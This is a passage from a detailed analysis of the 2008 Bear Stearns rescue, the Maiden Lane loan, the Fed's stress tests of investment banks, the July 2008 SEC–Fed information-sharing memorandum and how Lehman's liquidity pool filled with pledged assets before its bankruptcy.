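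Bear put up securities worth $13.8 billion, which implies an average haircut of 6.5 percent. They included mortgage securities, other asset-backed securities, municipal bonds and shares. JPMorgan set the haircuts and the New York Fed's supervision staff reviewed them.

As Bear's clearing bank, JPMorgan held much of this collateral and had been valuing it every day to protect its own daytime loans, which made it the best source available on Friday morning. But JPMorgan also stood to lose heavily if Bear failed during the day, and had nothing at stake in the new loan, so it had an incentive to value the collateral generously. The New York Fed's review gave some protection against this, because in a few hours its staff could confirm that the securities existed and compare the haircuts with those they applied to banks. They had much less chance of working out what the mortgage securities would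 fetch if Bear defaulted and every other lender was selling too. Geithner later wrote that "in reality, we'd be taking some risk".

The Federal Reserve also could not check whether $12.9 billion would be enough, because that depended on how many customers and lenders would leave on Friday, which no examiner could learn from Bear's books. JPMorgan announced the loan just before 9 a.m. Bear's shares rose by about 10 percent when trading opened, then fell by nearly 40 percent within half an hour. The rating agencies downgraded Bear that afternoon. State Street refused to lend to it overnight, even after Geithner called to point out that Bear had the Federal Reserve's backing.

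The companies' press releases had described a loan for "an initial period of up to 28 days", and Schwartz thought he had four weeks to find a solution. The Federal Reserve Board had authorized up to 28 days, but Baxter had drawn up an overnight loan, which ran until Monday because of the weekend. At 6:30 p.m. on Friday, Paulson and Geithner told Schwartz that he had to find a buyer by the end of the weekend, or there would be "nothing left to lend against".

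The collateral figures make that warning plausible. Bear's directors heard on Thursday night that the firm had $14 billion of collateral to borrow against, and on Friday the firm pledged $13.8 billion of it. If the New York Fed had known beforehand how little would be left, it could have said from the start that the loan would last only for the weekend.

Bear repaid the $12.9 billion loan on Monday 17 March, with nearly $4 million in interest, which is consistent with three nights at 3.5 percent a year. The repayment is weak evidence of the collateral's quality, because Bear had JPMorgan's backing by then.

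### The sale to JPMorgan

Bear approached several possible buyers over the weekend, including the private equity firm J.C. Flowers. Only JPMorgan was willing to buy the whole firm and immediately guarantee its short-term debts. JPMorgan's size was one reason. The FCIC also found that JPMorgan could move faster because it was already familiar with much of Bear's collateral. Other bidders had about two days to examine the whole firm.

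On Sunday morning JPMorgan's executives told the New York Fed that they had become much more worried about Bear's risks. The New York Fed had no authority to buy shares in either company and was not prepared to guarantee Bear's debts. Geithner thought it could have gained more time only by lending to Bear without a fixed limit while customers kept leaving. Instead, the New York Fed agreed in principle to lend JPMorgan $30 billion against Bear's mortgage assets. If the assets proved worth less than the loan, the New York Fed would take the loss.

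JPMorgan then offered $2 a share for Bear and guaranteed its short-term obligations. The first agreement had defects, and the parties spent the following week renegotiating it. Under the revised deal of 24 March, JPMorgan paid $10 a share and gave a more precise guarantee. It also agreed to take the first $1 billion of any loss on the mortgage assets, which reduced the New York Fed's loan to $29 billion.

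The Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC* sets out the final terms. A new company, Maiden Lane, bought about $30 billion of assets from Bear with roughly $29 billion from the New York Fed and $1 billion from JPMorgan. It would use the proceeds from the assets to pay its expenses first, then the New York Fed's principal and interest, then JPMorgan's. Anything left over would go to the New York Fed.

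Before interest and expenses, if Maiden Lane had sold the assets for $28.5 billion, JPMorgan would have lost its whole $1 billion and the New York Fed would have lost $500 million. Under the agreement of 16 March, the New York Fed would have lost all $1.5 billion. If the assets had sold for $32 billion, the New York Fed would have kept the $2 billion gain. An ordinary lender receives only principal and interest, so the arrangement was closer to buying the assets with a small cushion against losses.

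Bear itself had valued the assets at about $30 billion as of 14 March. The SEC already had reason to distrust Bear's mortgage models, and in mid-March there was little trading to check the prices against. Geithner defended the loan mainly by arguing that the New York Fed could hold the assets for up to ten years and did not have to sell in a panic. This was a sensible way to lend against something hard to value, but it exposed the government to changes in the mortgage market over that period. Paulson acknowledged in a letter that any loss could reduce the profits that the Federal Reserve pays to the Treasury.

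In June 2012 the New York Fed announced that Maiden Lane had repaid its loan in full, with interest, so the assets were good enough for a lender that could wait four years. Nobody could have established that in March 2008, and a private lender that needed its money back the next morning would still have been right to refuse the assets as collateral.

### What earlier warning would have allowed

Even if the Federal Reserve had known on Thursday 6 March that Bear would run out of cash a week later, it probably could not have made the same loan that day. Section 13(3) required evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks, and Bear was still borrowing normally and had $21 billion in its liquidity pool.

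The Federal Reserve could have prepared. Its examiners could have gone through the collateral during working hours and set their own haircuts. Its lawyers could have written a loan whose length everyone understood. Bear could have shown its books to several bidders, which might have produced a second offer and strengthened the government's negotiating position with JPMorgan.

Senator Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Banking Committee, wondered whether Bear would have survived if the Federal Reserve had opened the discount window to all the investment banks earlier. He pointed out that the Fed's vice chairman had rejected the idea in front of his committee only two weeks before the rescue. The Fed's lending program for primary dealers opened on Monday 17 March, after Bear had agreed to be sold.

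The program probably would not have saved Bear as an independent firm if it had opened a week earlier. Money and Banking's *Liquidity Runs* compares Bear's $18 billion pool with over $130 billion of collateralized borrowing at the end of November 2007. The program could have replaced some of that borrowing, but only against collateral that the Federal Reserve would accept, and hedge funds could still have moved their accounts elsewhere. State Street's refusal on Friday also shows that the Federal Reserve's support did not automatically bring lenders back. However, the Friday loan singled out Bear as a firm in trouble, which a program open to twenty dealers would have done less clearly. A week's warning would probably have made an orderly sale easier, but Bear would probably still have had to be sold.

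A warning in March 2007, a year before the run, would have left Bear time to sell many of its mortgages, raise equity or borrow for longer terms. Some of its managers wanted to sell that summer. Wendy de Monchaux, the head of proprietary trading, urged Thomas Marano, the head of the mortgage business, to trim the portfolio. Bear reduced it in the last quarter of 2007, but the FCIC judged the reduction too small and too late.

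But the SEC had much of this information at the time and did not use it to make Bear change course. Halloran, Cox's adviser, told the FCIC that he had asked Sirri, "Why can't we make them reduce risk?" By Halloran's account, Sirri replied that the SEC's job was to protect customers' assets, not to tell the banks how to run their companies. The Federal Reserve might have pressed harder because it might have to lend. But it had no legal power over Bear's parent company and would have had to persuade Bear or the SEC to act.

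A year might also have been enough for Congress to act. Cox told the Senate that a 1991 law had given regulators a framework for dealing with failing commercial banks, but that no comparable framework existed for investment banks. With one, officials on 14 March would have had a third option besides lending and bankruptcy. Congress was unlikely to pass such a law in 2007 based on confidential worries about a single firm, but regulators could have argued for it on general grounds without naming Bear.

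It is harder to say whether better information would have changed the decision on Friday, because Bear's own condition was not the main reason for lending. More detail about Bear's cash would not have made Bernanke or Paulson less worried about the effects of its failure. Bernanke told the FCIC that Bear was "not that big a firm", and that he wanted to save it because its failure would have brought down the tri-party repo market. Paulson thought Lehman Brothers would have failed almost immediately after Bear.

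Better information about other firms' potential losses might have changed the decision. The Cato Institute observes that officials dealing with a run sometimes speculate about its wider effects, and in Bear's case they had little choice. They discovered the credit default swaps only during the night. With a week to find out which firms would lose money and how much, they might have decided that the system could withstand a bankruptcy, or they might have become more frightened. Dudley and McConnell opposed the loan on the information available, so the decision was closer than the later testimony suggests. Even so, earlier warning would more likely have improved the terms and the preparation than led the Federal Reserve to let Bear fail.

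### Whether the rescue encouraged risk-taking

Moral hazard is the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear the losses. At the April hearing, Senator Richard Shelby warned that other large firms might now expect to keep their profits in good years and have the government bail them out when they lost money. Senator Jim Bunning called the rescue "socialism" and asked how big a firm had to be before it was too big to fail.

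Geithner conceded that the rescue and the new lending program would affect incentives, but argued that a default would have hurt people and companies that had behaved prudently. He also said that Bear's owners and employees had suffered so badly that no owner, executive or director "would want to be in Bear Stearns' position".

The second argument is strong when applied to shareholders. Bear's shares had peaked at $168 about a year earlier, so even the improved price of $10 was a 94 percent loss. The government had wanted the price to be low. Robert Steel of the Treasury told the senators there was a view that it should be "toward the low end" because public money was involved. Bernanke testified that the Federal Reserve had no interest in the price. The minutes of Bear's board, however, record an understanding that neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury would support a deal that gave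 shareholders much.

The argument is weaker for executives. The FCIC calculated that in the years before the collapse, Bear's five top executives had taken home more in cash and share sales than the SEC's annual budget. They lost a great deal on the shares they still held, but they kept that money. An executive considering a risky strategy might find that outcome acceptable.

Geithner's second argument does not apply to lenders. JPMorgan's guarantee protected those still lending to Bear, including any who had never looked closely at its mortgages. Lenders' caution is supposed to restrain firms that borrow as heavily as Bear did, but they learned that lending to such a firm could be safe even when it failed. To defend protecting them, Geithner has to rely on his first argument, that the alternative was worse. This may well be true, but it would be equally true in the next panic, and lenders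 could work that out.

The expectation of rescue predated Bear Stearns. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of “Too-Big-to-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010) traces it through a series of bank rescues, including that of Continental Illinois, the seventh largest American bank, in 1984. After the investment bank Drexel failed, large Wall Street firms urged Congress to make it easier for the Federal Reserve to lend to firms like them under Section 13(3), and Congress did so in 1991. In 1998 the Federal Reserve organized a group of banks and securities firms to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund. By the early 2000s some observers predicted that the Federal Reserve would support big firms other than banks in a crisis.

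The rescue of Bear confirmed that prediction, and this time the Federal Reserve lent its own money. The FCIC found that some investors and lenders believed the rescue had set a precedent. No one knows how much more this belief led them to lend to the remaining investment banks, because they were also reacting to the new lending program, which made those banks safer to lend to while it lasted.

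## The repairs after the rescue: examiners on site, joint stress tests and the July 2008 memorandum

On Sunday 16 March, the day JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns, the Federal Reserve offered overnight loans to every primary dealer. These included the four remaining big investment banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers, none of which the Federal Reserve supervised. On Monday the New York Fed began putting examiners inside all four. It then designed stress tests with the SEC, and in July the two agencies signed an agreement on sharing what they learned.

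### A lender to firms it did not supervise

The new program, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, again relied on Section 13(3). According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010), dealers could pledge whatever collateral the New York Fed already accepted in its own tri-party repo, as well as investment-grade corporate bonds, municipal bonds, mortgage securities and other asset-backed securities, as long as a price was available. The program was to last at least six months. Dealers paid the discount window's interest rate, plus extra fees if they borrowed regularly.

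An offer like this exposes the lender even when nobody borrows. A money market fund can lend to Lehman with less worry if it knows Lehman could repay it tomorrow with money from the Federal Reserve. But the Federal Reserve has then agreed to replace the fund just when the fund becomes too worried to keep lending. In an email to Bernanke and Geithner on 17 June, Dudley wrote that the amounts borrowed didn't matter, because the facility "underpins the triparty repo system". He thought Lehman might have had "a full blown liquidity crisis" without it.

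Lehman had by then taken loans on only seven days, never more than $2.7 billion, and it described them to the Federal Reserve as tests. On 20 July Patrick Parkinson, an official at the Federal Reserve Board, considered the effect of lending Lehman as much as $200 billion, more than fifteen times the emergency loan to Bear. He doubted that even this would save the firm without a buyer.

Dealers could also prepare collateral to suit the rules of the new facility, the PDCF. Lehman Brothers' *Presentation to the Federal Reserve* (2008), dated 28 May, said the bank could turn corporate loans into investment-grade securities within a week or two. In one deal, it packaged $2.8 billion of loans into $2.26 billion of notes rated A and a riskier remainder that it funded itself. Lehman said such deals had created $16 billion of liquidity since the start of the year. Phillip Swagel, an assistant secretary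 at the Treasury, had complained in April that Lehman was doing this "to game the PDCF".

Lehman could answer that packaging loans was an ordinary business, and that the remainder gave the rated notes a 20 percent cushion against losses. But a lender that relied on the rating would not know what the loans were worth, so the Federal Reserve needed people who could examine them.

### The teams inside the banks

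The Federal Reserve had no new legal right to enter the investment banks, but the banks had reason to cooperate with a possible lender. Bernanke later told a House committee that the Federal Reserve was at the banks in 2008 mainly as a lender, not a regulator. Its staff wanted to know whether each bank had enough cash to meet its commitments and enough capital to absorb its probable losses. The FCIC found that officials from the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were now at the banks full time, which the SEC's staff had never been.

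The teams sent back reports every day. The New York Fed's *Lehman IB Update* (2008) for 25 June, for example, combines news from Lehman's treasurer with public market prices. It reports that Freddie Mac had renewed a $1 billion one-month loan, and gives Lehman's latest share price and the cost of insuring its debt. Kirsten Harlow of the New York Fed also sent round a summary covering all four banks. Her tables listed how much each bank's lenders had declined to renew that day and how much cash its parent company held. On 18 June Goldman Sachs had $98.7 billion, Morgan Stanley $77.6 billion, Merrill Lynch $66.1 billion and Lehman $43.1 billion. The summary included a note that the figures on lenders might be incomplete.

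This was close to what the Federal Reserve had lacked in March. The Federal Reserve could also combine what an investment bank's staff reported with what its own examiners heard at the commercial banks they already supervised. On 19 June the team at Lehman reported that the French bank Natixis was ending all its business with the firm. The team at Citigroup reported that Citigroup was cutting the credit it gave Lehman for settling trades from about $20 billion to between $10 billion and $12 billion. The two reports were more alarming together than either would have been alone. A Board official who read them the next morning wrote, "this is not sounding good at all".

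Harlow's email went to 38 addresses, all at the Federal Reserve. The SEC had its own staff at the banks and may have heard the same news from them. But the Federal Reserve was Citigroup's group supervisor, so the SEC would have had more trouble learning about Citigroup's decision on its own.

Examiners also gave the New York Fed time to value collateral. For the Bear loan, its staff had spent part of a night reviewing haircuts that JPMorgan had set. In July they calculated their own haircuts for Lehman. They measured how much the prices of each type of security moved from day to day, took a value near the worst on record, and scaled it up to the month they allowed for selling. A typical daily movement of 1 percent becomes about 4.6 percent over 21 trading days, because independent movements partly cancel out, so the total grows with the square root of the number of days. They increased the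 haircuts for securities whose prices tended to jump.

A memo to Geithner on 11 July applied these haircuts to the $236.5 billion of securities that Lehman had pledged in US repo. Nearly three-quarters were government or government-backed securities, so the average haircut was only 5.5 percent, compared with 2.3 percent at JPMorgan. The difference was much greater for riskier collateral. The staff wanted 15 percent on highly rated asset-backed securities, where JPMorgan charged 3 percent. Under the New York Fed's terms, Lehman would have had to pledge $13.1 billion more than it borrowed, compared with about $5.5 billion under JPMorgan's.

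The New York Fed still depended on Lehman for the list of securities, and it based its haircuts on market indexes, not on the particular bonds Lehman owned. Its staff did not know exactly how many of the municipal bonds were investment grade and relied on being told that the vast majority were. Still, this was a great improvement on March, because the staff had done the work before anyone asked for the money.

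### What the stress tests assumed

The SEC's older test had assumed that repo lenders would keep lending. In the spring of 2008 the two agencies and the four banks developed scenarios in which many of them stopped. The agencies called the harsher one "Bear Stearns" and a milder one "Bear Stearns Light". The work was joint in principle, but The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes the Lehman bankruptcy examiner's finding that the SEC deferred to the New York Fed on devising tougher scenarios.

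The agencies left many choices in the stress tests to the banks. The SEC and New York Fed's *Joint Request from SEC and FRBNY* (2008), dated 20 May, asked each bank to imagine a severe loss of repo funding for everything except government and government-backed securities. The bank decided how many lenders would leave and how fast, and had to document its assumptions. It then had to forecast its cash daily for the first two weeks and weekly for the next two, without counting on the Federal Reserve's new lending programs. Excluding those programs was sensible, because including emergency loans would have hidden how much the Federal Reserve might need to lend.

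In June the New York Fed ran a test with many of the assumptions fixed in advance, although the banks' scenarios still differed where their businesses did. The New York Fed's *Primary Dealer Monitoring* (2008) gives the main ones, for a period of four weeks:

| Source of funding | Share that the bank loses |
|---|---|
| Unsecured borrowing | 100% |
| Repo backed by government and government-backed securities | 0% |
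| Repo backed by other liquid bonds or by liquid shares | 20% |
| Repo backed by less liquid bonds or shares | 50% |
| Repo backed by illiquid bonds | 100% |
| Cash that hedge funds and other customers keep at the bank | 50% |

A bank with $10 billion of repo against each of the four grades of bonds would therefore lose $17 billion of its $40 billion. The size of the loss depended on the quality of the bank's collateral, which the SEC's single figure for unsecured debt had not taken into account.

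Lehman failed the stress test. It would have needed $14 billion to repay departing unsecured lenders, $32 billion for repo lenders, $8 billion for loan commitments and similar obligations, and $13 billion for derivatives collateral and customers' withdrawals, a total of $66 billion after rounding. Lehman had $51 billion, including its bank credit lines, which was 78 percent of what it needed. The New York Fed recommended that it make up the $15 billion shortfall by borrowing for longer, selling assets or holding more cash.

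Merrill Lynch also failed the stress test, and the FCIC reports that it held the same percentage of the cash it needed as Lehman did. The New York Fed's staff criticized Merrill's large holdings of illiquid bonds and wrote that its cash pool was low, "a fact [the company] does not acknowledge". The staff judged Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley relatively sound.

The test was milder than Bear's experience in one respect, because some of Bear's lenders had refused to accept even Treasury securities as collateral. This flaw matters less than it may appear, since a bank that gets its Treasuries back can usually sell them quickly.

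### How Lehman passed and failed the same kind of test

Lehman ran its own versions of the stress tests and passed several of them. The results below come from Lehman's documents, the New York Fed's test and *From Bear to Lehman* (2012), an article by the American television program Frontline. A minus sign means Lehman ran out of cash in that test.

| Date of the figures | Scenario | Cash left after the test, $ billion |
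|---|---|---|
| May | "Bear Stearns" | −84 |
| May | "Bear Stearns Light" | −15 |
| About 20 May | Lehman's first version | 20.5 |
| About 20 May | Lehman's later version, applied to the same date | −6.0 |
| 22 May to 10 June | New York Fed's June test | −15 |
| 25 June | Lehman's later version | 13.1 |
| 30 July | Lehman's later version | 11.9 |

Lehman's two results for about 20 May are the most revealing because both start from the same $44.4 billion of cash. In the first version, which it presented to the Federal Reserve on 28 May, Lehman assumed that it could sell $16 billion of assets during the crisis and that repo lenders would withdraw half their loans against highly rated asset-backed securities. In the later version, it assumed no asset sales and a 60 percent withdrawal by those lenders. These and similar changes turned a surplus of $20.5 billion into a deficit. Lehman Brothers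 (2008) reported the deficit in August, when it recalculated the May test to make the results comparable. Under the later assumptions, Lehman would have failed the test in May, the same month it told the Federal Reserve that it had a "liquidity fortress".

The disagreement in June is less damning. The New York Fed found a shortage of $15 billion and Lehman found a surplus of $13.1 billion, a gap of about $28 billion. But the New York Fed's figures were older, and Lehman calculated that it had improved its position by $19 billion between 20 May and 25 June, mainly by holding more cash and reducing its riskier repo. If that cash was available, about two-thirds of the gap came from the difference in dates and the rest from a disagreement over how badly lenders would behave.

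The SEC and the New York Fed could make these comparisons because they had asked for the assumptions as well as the result. An official who received only the last line of Lehman's May presentation would have seen just a surplus of $20.5 billion.

### The memorandum

The Federal Reserve and the SEC had staff in the same buildings and equal access to the data for the stress tests, yet each later said that the other had withheld its analyses and conclusions for months. The Federal Reserve told Lehman's bankruptcy examiner that the SEC had declined to share two reviews comparing the banks' liquidity and their exposure to commercial property. The SEC replied that these were unfinished drafts. The Federal Reserve's teams also doubted that the SEC's staff had the expertise to evaluate the data, which probably made both agencies less willing to share.

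On 7 July 2008 Cox and Bernanke signed the SEC and Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding*. These are the provisions that mattered most for the investment banks:

| Clause | What the agencies agreed |
|---|---|
| 2 | The memorandum creates no binding obligations and no rights that anyone can enforce |
| 5 | Neither agency has to create or keep any information |
| 8 | Each will try to tell the other about issues that may affect its work, in advance where feasible |
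| 10 | They will try to meet at least once a quarter to discuss the banks' finances and controls |
| 11 and 12 | Each will give the other information and analysis on the investment banks' capital, liquidity and funding, "on an ongoing basis to the extent requested" |
| 14 | The SEC will do the same for primary dealers and their parent companies |
| 16 | Staff will settle later which reports to share, how often and with whom |
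| 17 | They will cooperate in collecting data on liquidity, setting expectations for the banks and checking compliance |
| 26 | Neither will pass the information to outsiders without giving the other notice and time to object |
| 27 | The SEC accepts some limits on using the information in enforcement cases, and so does the Federal Reserve |

Either agency could also end the agreement with 30 days' written notice.

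Quarterly meetings would have been too infrequent to help in a run like Bear's, which took four days. They suited slower problems, such as Bear's growing stock of mortgages. For urgent matters, the agencies had to rely on clause 8 and on informal contact between their staff, which the memorandum also encouraged.

"To the extent requested" is the weakest phrase in the document, because an official has to know that a report exists before asking for it. The words "on an ongoing basis" partly offset this weakness. The New York Fed could have asked once for the summary of each parent company's cash that the SEC received every evening, and kept receiving it. Whether it got such a report therefore depended on the arrangements that clause 16 left to the staff.

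Clause 5 created a gap that was harder to close. If the SEC had no list of each bank's repo lenders, with the amounts and due dates of their loans, the Federal Reserve could not have required it to compile one. An agency has good reason to refuse an open-ended demand on its staff's time, especially when it is as short of inspectors as the SEC was. Clause 17 offered a way round this by letting the two agencies collect information together, including by visiting the banks.

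Clause 17 also did the most to give the Federal Reserve influence. The Federal Reserve had no legal power to tell Goldman Sachs how much cash to hold, but the SEC now promised to cooperate with it in setting that standard. The clause preserved each agency's independence, so the SEC could still decide alone if they disagreed.

The confidentiality rule in clause 26 left out the Treasury, which had joined the decision on Bear in March. To show Treasury officials the SEC's figures, the Federal Reserve first had to notify the SEC in writing and allow a reasonable time for objections. In an emergency the SEC would probably have agreed within minutes, but someone would still have had to remember to notify it.

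### Keeping supervision apart from enforcement

Cox told the FCIC that the memorandum was needed partly because the Federal Reserve was reluctant to share supervisory information with the SEC. He said the Fed feared that banks would be less forthcoming if the SEC might use what they said to take action against them.

The fear was reasonable. Suppose a bank's treasurer tells a Federal Reserve examiner that a fifth of the bank's cash pool would take weeks to sell, just after the finance chief told investors that all of it is as good as cash. The Federal Reserve can use this to set a larger haircut, but the SEC's enforcement lawyers can also use it as evidence that the bank misled investors. If they do, treasurers at other banks will be more careful about what they tell examiners, and the Federal Reserve will know less before its next loan.

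Clause 27 dealt with this by setting different rules for different kinds of information. Each agency needed the other's written consent to use the other's analysis, opinions or findings in an enforcement case. The SEC had more freedom with the underlying facts. In investigations and lawsuits, it could use nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve had obtained from an investment bank, but it needed the Federal Reserve's written consent to disclose that information to the public or any third party. For information that these rules did not cover, the agencies agreed to correct problems through supervision first and turn to enforcement only if that failed.

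This would have only partly reassured a bank's lawyer. The treasurer's remark about the cash pool is closer to a fact than to an examiner's opinion, so the SEC could have used it to start an investigation. The Federal Reserve could then have kept the remark out of a public complaint. But the SEC, as the bank's supervisor, could have asked the bank for the same information directly and might no longer have needed the remark.

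The protection also harmed investors, whom the SEC exists to protect. At a hearing recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), Representative Anna Eshoo described how San Mateo County in California lost $155 million it had invested in Lehman's securities. Representative Ed Perlmutter, whose Colorado district also had losses, complained that regulators had seen Lehman's troubles but "didn't share it with the little guys". Publishing what examiners knew could have started the run they were trying to prevent, but people who bought Lehman's debt in the meantime could not know what the government had found.

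### Why it took 113 days, and how people reacted

The agencies signed the memorandum 113 days after the Federal Reserve opened its lending program. The most likely reason for the delay is the enforcement problem. The agencies had opposing interests in it, and clause 27 reads like the result of a negotiation because it sets separate rules for several kinds of information. They may also have felt little urgency, because their staff were already working at the banks and Bernanke had told the Senate on 3 April that the Federal Reserve had the information it needed.

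Congress objected too late to explain most of the delay. On 27 June, Senators Dodd and Shelby, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Banking Committee, asked Cox and Bernanke not to carry out the agreement until the senators could judge whether it was in the country's interest. Hamilton explains in *Key Senators Assert Oversight of SEC-FED MOU on Investment Banks* that the senators worried the agencies were building a new system of regulation without Congress. Congress had authorized neither permanent Federal Reserve lending to investment banks nor the CSE program.

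The published text seems to have satisfied Dodd, who endorsed it because it gave neither agency new powers and left larger reforms to Congress. For the same reason, others wondered what it would achieve. Oliver Ireland, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, said in American Banker's *Fed-SEC Memo Vague on Sharing Oversight Power*, "Either you have a vote or you don't, and there is no vote here." Gil Schwartz, another former Federal Reserve lawyer, thought the memorandum would give the central bank real influence over the SEC's requirements, because "the Fed is the one that has the money".

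Schwartz was probably closer to the truth about the banks, which had let examiners in because they might need loans. Ireland's point applied better to the SEC, which did not need to borrow. If the SEC decided that a report was still a draft, the memorandum gave the Federal Reserve no way to obtain it.

Cox called the agreement "smart government", and Bernanke said in the Federal Reserve (2008) announcement that he was pleased with it. The next day, in remarks reproduced in Wrightson's *Fed-SEC Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), he explained why it was not enough and suggested that Congress consider making supervision of the parent companies compulsory and letting the regulator set standards for capital, liquidity and risk management. Two days later he added that the rules should not stifle innovation or drive risky business to less regulated firms or abroad.

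### Choices for anyone drafting such an agreement

An agency can share information with another agency on request or automatically. Sharing on request keeps the volume manageable and limits how many people see confidential data, but it fails when the agency that would have to ask doesn't know what is happening. In Bear's last week, a Federal Reserve official asked the SEC about Bear's cash, but not until Wednesday.

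An automatic alert might have warned the Federal Reserve a day earlier. Suppose the SEC had promised to notify it whenever a bank's liquidity pool fell by a fifth or more in one day. On the unadjusted figures, Bear's pool fell by 36 percent on Tuesday 11 March, so the alert would have gone out that evening. On the figures adjusted for customers' money, the pool rose on Tuesday and then fell by about 22 percent on Wednesday, if Wednesday's figure needed no adjustment. Whoever drafts such a rule therefore has to decide in advance which figure triggers the alert. The bookkeeping error in January would also have set it off, but a phone call could have explained the error, and the Federal Reserve would have learned how poor Bear's records were.

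The drafter also has to choose between raw data and analysis. Analysis saves the recipient time, but it answers the question the sender cared about, as when the SEC assured the Federal Reserve in March that Bear's capital was "fine". Lehman's tests are a better argument for raw data, because the same $44.4 billion led to opposite conclusions under different assumptions. A recipient of raw data needs enough skilled staff to do its own calculations, which the New York Fed had. However, Clause 27 protected an agency's analysis from enforcement more strongly than it protected the facts, so a Federal Reserve official worried about frightening the banks had a reason to share conclusions and withhold the underlying figures.

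The harder question is whether to make the agreement binding. Agencies can write a nonbinding one without Congress and change it as they learn. At the 2010 hearing, Representative Spencer Bachus argued that regulators needed no new law to share information and had failed to do their jobs. Perlmutter preferred a council where regulators would be "forced to talk" about the largest firms. A legal duty would have made it harder for the SEC to hold back a review because it was a draft, and would have protected employees who shared one before their superiors were ready. But it would have taken longer to obtain, and even a nonbinding agreement took nearly four months that year.

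A binding duty to share would still have covered only the information the agencies had, and both agencies depended on the banks' consent to get it. To guarantee the supply of information, Congress would also have had to require the banks to provide it.

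## Whether better data led to earlier action: Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

After Bear Stearns collapsed, Lehman Brothers gave the SEC and the New York Fed an estimate of its liquidity pool every day, and both agencies had staff at the bank. By late August the agencies knew that clearing banks had a hold on billions of dollars in that pool. Lehman kept telling investors that it had more than $40 billion available, and neither agency made it publish a lower figure. By Friday 12 September Lehman could readily turn only $2.4 billion of the pool into cash, and on Monday its parent company filed for bankruptcy.

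### How pledged assets came to fill Lehman's pool

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), prepared for the bankruptcy court, traces the problem to Lehman's clearing banks, which lent to Lehman during the day. One of them, JPMorgan, had always accepted Lehman's collateral at full value. From 17 March 2008 it phased in haircuts on its daytime loans, so Lehman had to hand over more securities to borrow the same amount. Other banks that settled Lehman's trades made their own demands.

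| Date in 2008 | Bank | What Lehman handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Citigroup | A $2 billion cash deposit |
| From 19 June | JPMorgan | Securities, at first with a face value of about $5.7 billion |
| 25 August | Bank of America | $500 million |
| 28 August to 2 September | HSBC | Nearly $1 billion in cash |
| 9 to 12 September | JPMorgan | More than $8 billion in cash and money market funds |

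Lehman counted most of this in its liquidity pool. It could argue that the Citigroup money was still its own, because nobody had put the terms of the deposit in writing and Lehman believed it could take the cash back. But Lehman's treasurer, Paolo Tonucci, told the New York Fed in July that Citigroup would stop settling Lehman's trades if the firm withdrew all or most of the money. HSBC returned Lehman's deposit for a few days at the end of August, to help Lehman with its quarter-end figures, and then got it back. In September Lehman asked JPMorgan for the right to recall its cash at three days' notice, so that it could keep counting the cash as liquid.

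Some of the securities, including packages of loans that Lehman had put together itself, would have been hard to sell even if no bank had held them as collateral. Citigroup could not find market prices for several of these packages when Lehman offered them, and one of its bankers called them "bottom of the barrel".

Arthur Angulo of the New York Fed saw one argument for counting the collateral at JPMorgan. A clearing bank might require $5 billion of extra collateral from a dealer with $100 billion of repo. If lenders withdraw $40 billion, the clearing bank's daytime loan shrinks and the bank requires only $3 billion, so the dealer gets $2 billion back and can borrow against it elsewhere. The collateral is therefore of some use in a run by repo lenders, but the dealer cannot use it for anything else, such as a payment on a derivatives contract, because it cannot withdraw the collateral while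 it still needs the clearing bank.

During its last week, Lehman sorted the pool by how easily it could raise cash from each part. The table combines figures, in billions of dollars, from Valukas's report and his testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. Lehman put a small remainder in a middle category.

| Date | Whole pool | Easy to turn into cash | Hard to turn into cash |
|---|---|---|---|
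| End of the previous week | 42.1 | 33.8 | Not stated |
| 9 September | 40.6 | 24.7 | 15.0 |
| 10 September | 37.6 | 9.4 | 27.3 |
| 11 September | Not stated | 7.0 | Not stated |
| 12 September | 32.5 | 1.4 | 30.1 |

On the morning of 10 September Lehman's finance chief, Ian Lowitt, told investors that the bank's liquidity position "remains very strong" and that the pool had stood at $41 billion the night before. He did not mention the clearing banks. The next day analysts at Buckingham Research cited the pool in judging the risk of a run very low. Lehman did not send the SEC and the New York Fed its breakdown of the pool until the weekend. Tonucci later calculated that the parent was left with less than $2 billion of free cash during the day, while its London broker-dealer expected to be $4.5 billion short on Monday.

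### What each agency knew, and when

The SEC and the Federal Reserve signed their agreement on sharing information on 7 July 2008. Most of the lapses came afterwards.

| Date | What the agency learned | What it did | Before or after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | The SEC learned of the Citigroup deposit | Subtracted it from its own estimate, but let Lehman go on counting it | Before |
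| 14 July | The New York Fed recorded Tonucci's remark about Citigroup | Let Lehman go on counting the deposit | After |
| 20 August | New York Fed staff concluded that Lehman had $7 billion less than it reported | Subtracted the $7 billion privately, and apparently did not make sure the SEC knew | After |
| Late August | The SEC heard that JPMorgan wanted $5 billion of collateral | Accepted Tonucci's assurance that this would "not affect" the pool | After |
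| 12 September | An SEC analyst realized that clearing banks held almost the whole pool | Told the New York Fed, but the SEC did not make Lehman announce it | After |

In late August Tonucci gave both agencies the same assurance. The New York Fed's staff already had reason to doubt it. Jan Voigts, who followed Lehman's liquidity from inside the bank, had noticed that the pool hardly changed while the clearing banks took more and more collateral. He had also compared Lehman's transfers between its subsidiaries to three-card monte, a street swindle. The SEC's staff had no such warning, and they had not asked whether there were other deposits like the one at Citigroup, which they had known about since June. A phone call between the agencies could have given the SEC the $7 billion figure more than three weeks before the bankruptcy.

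Valukas told the House committee that the New York Fed learned of the Citigroup deposit months after the SEC did. The New York Fed's daily report for 14 July suggests that the delay was closer to one month. The New York Fed did not know about the deposit at first. On 16 June, four days after Lehman made it, the New York Fed's monitor reported no adverse information on liquidity, according to a chronology by the FCIC (2010).

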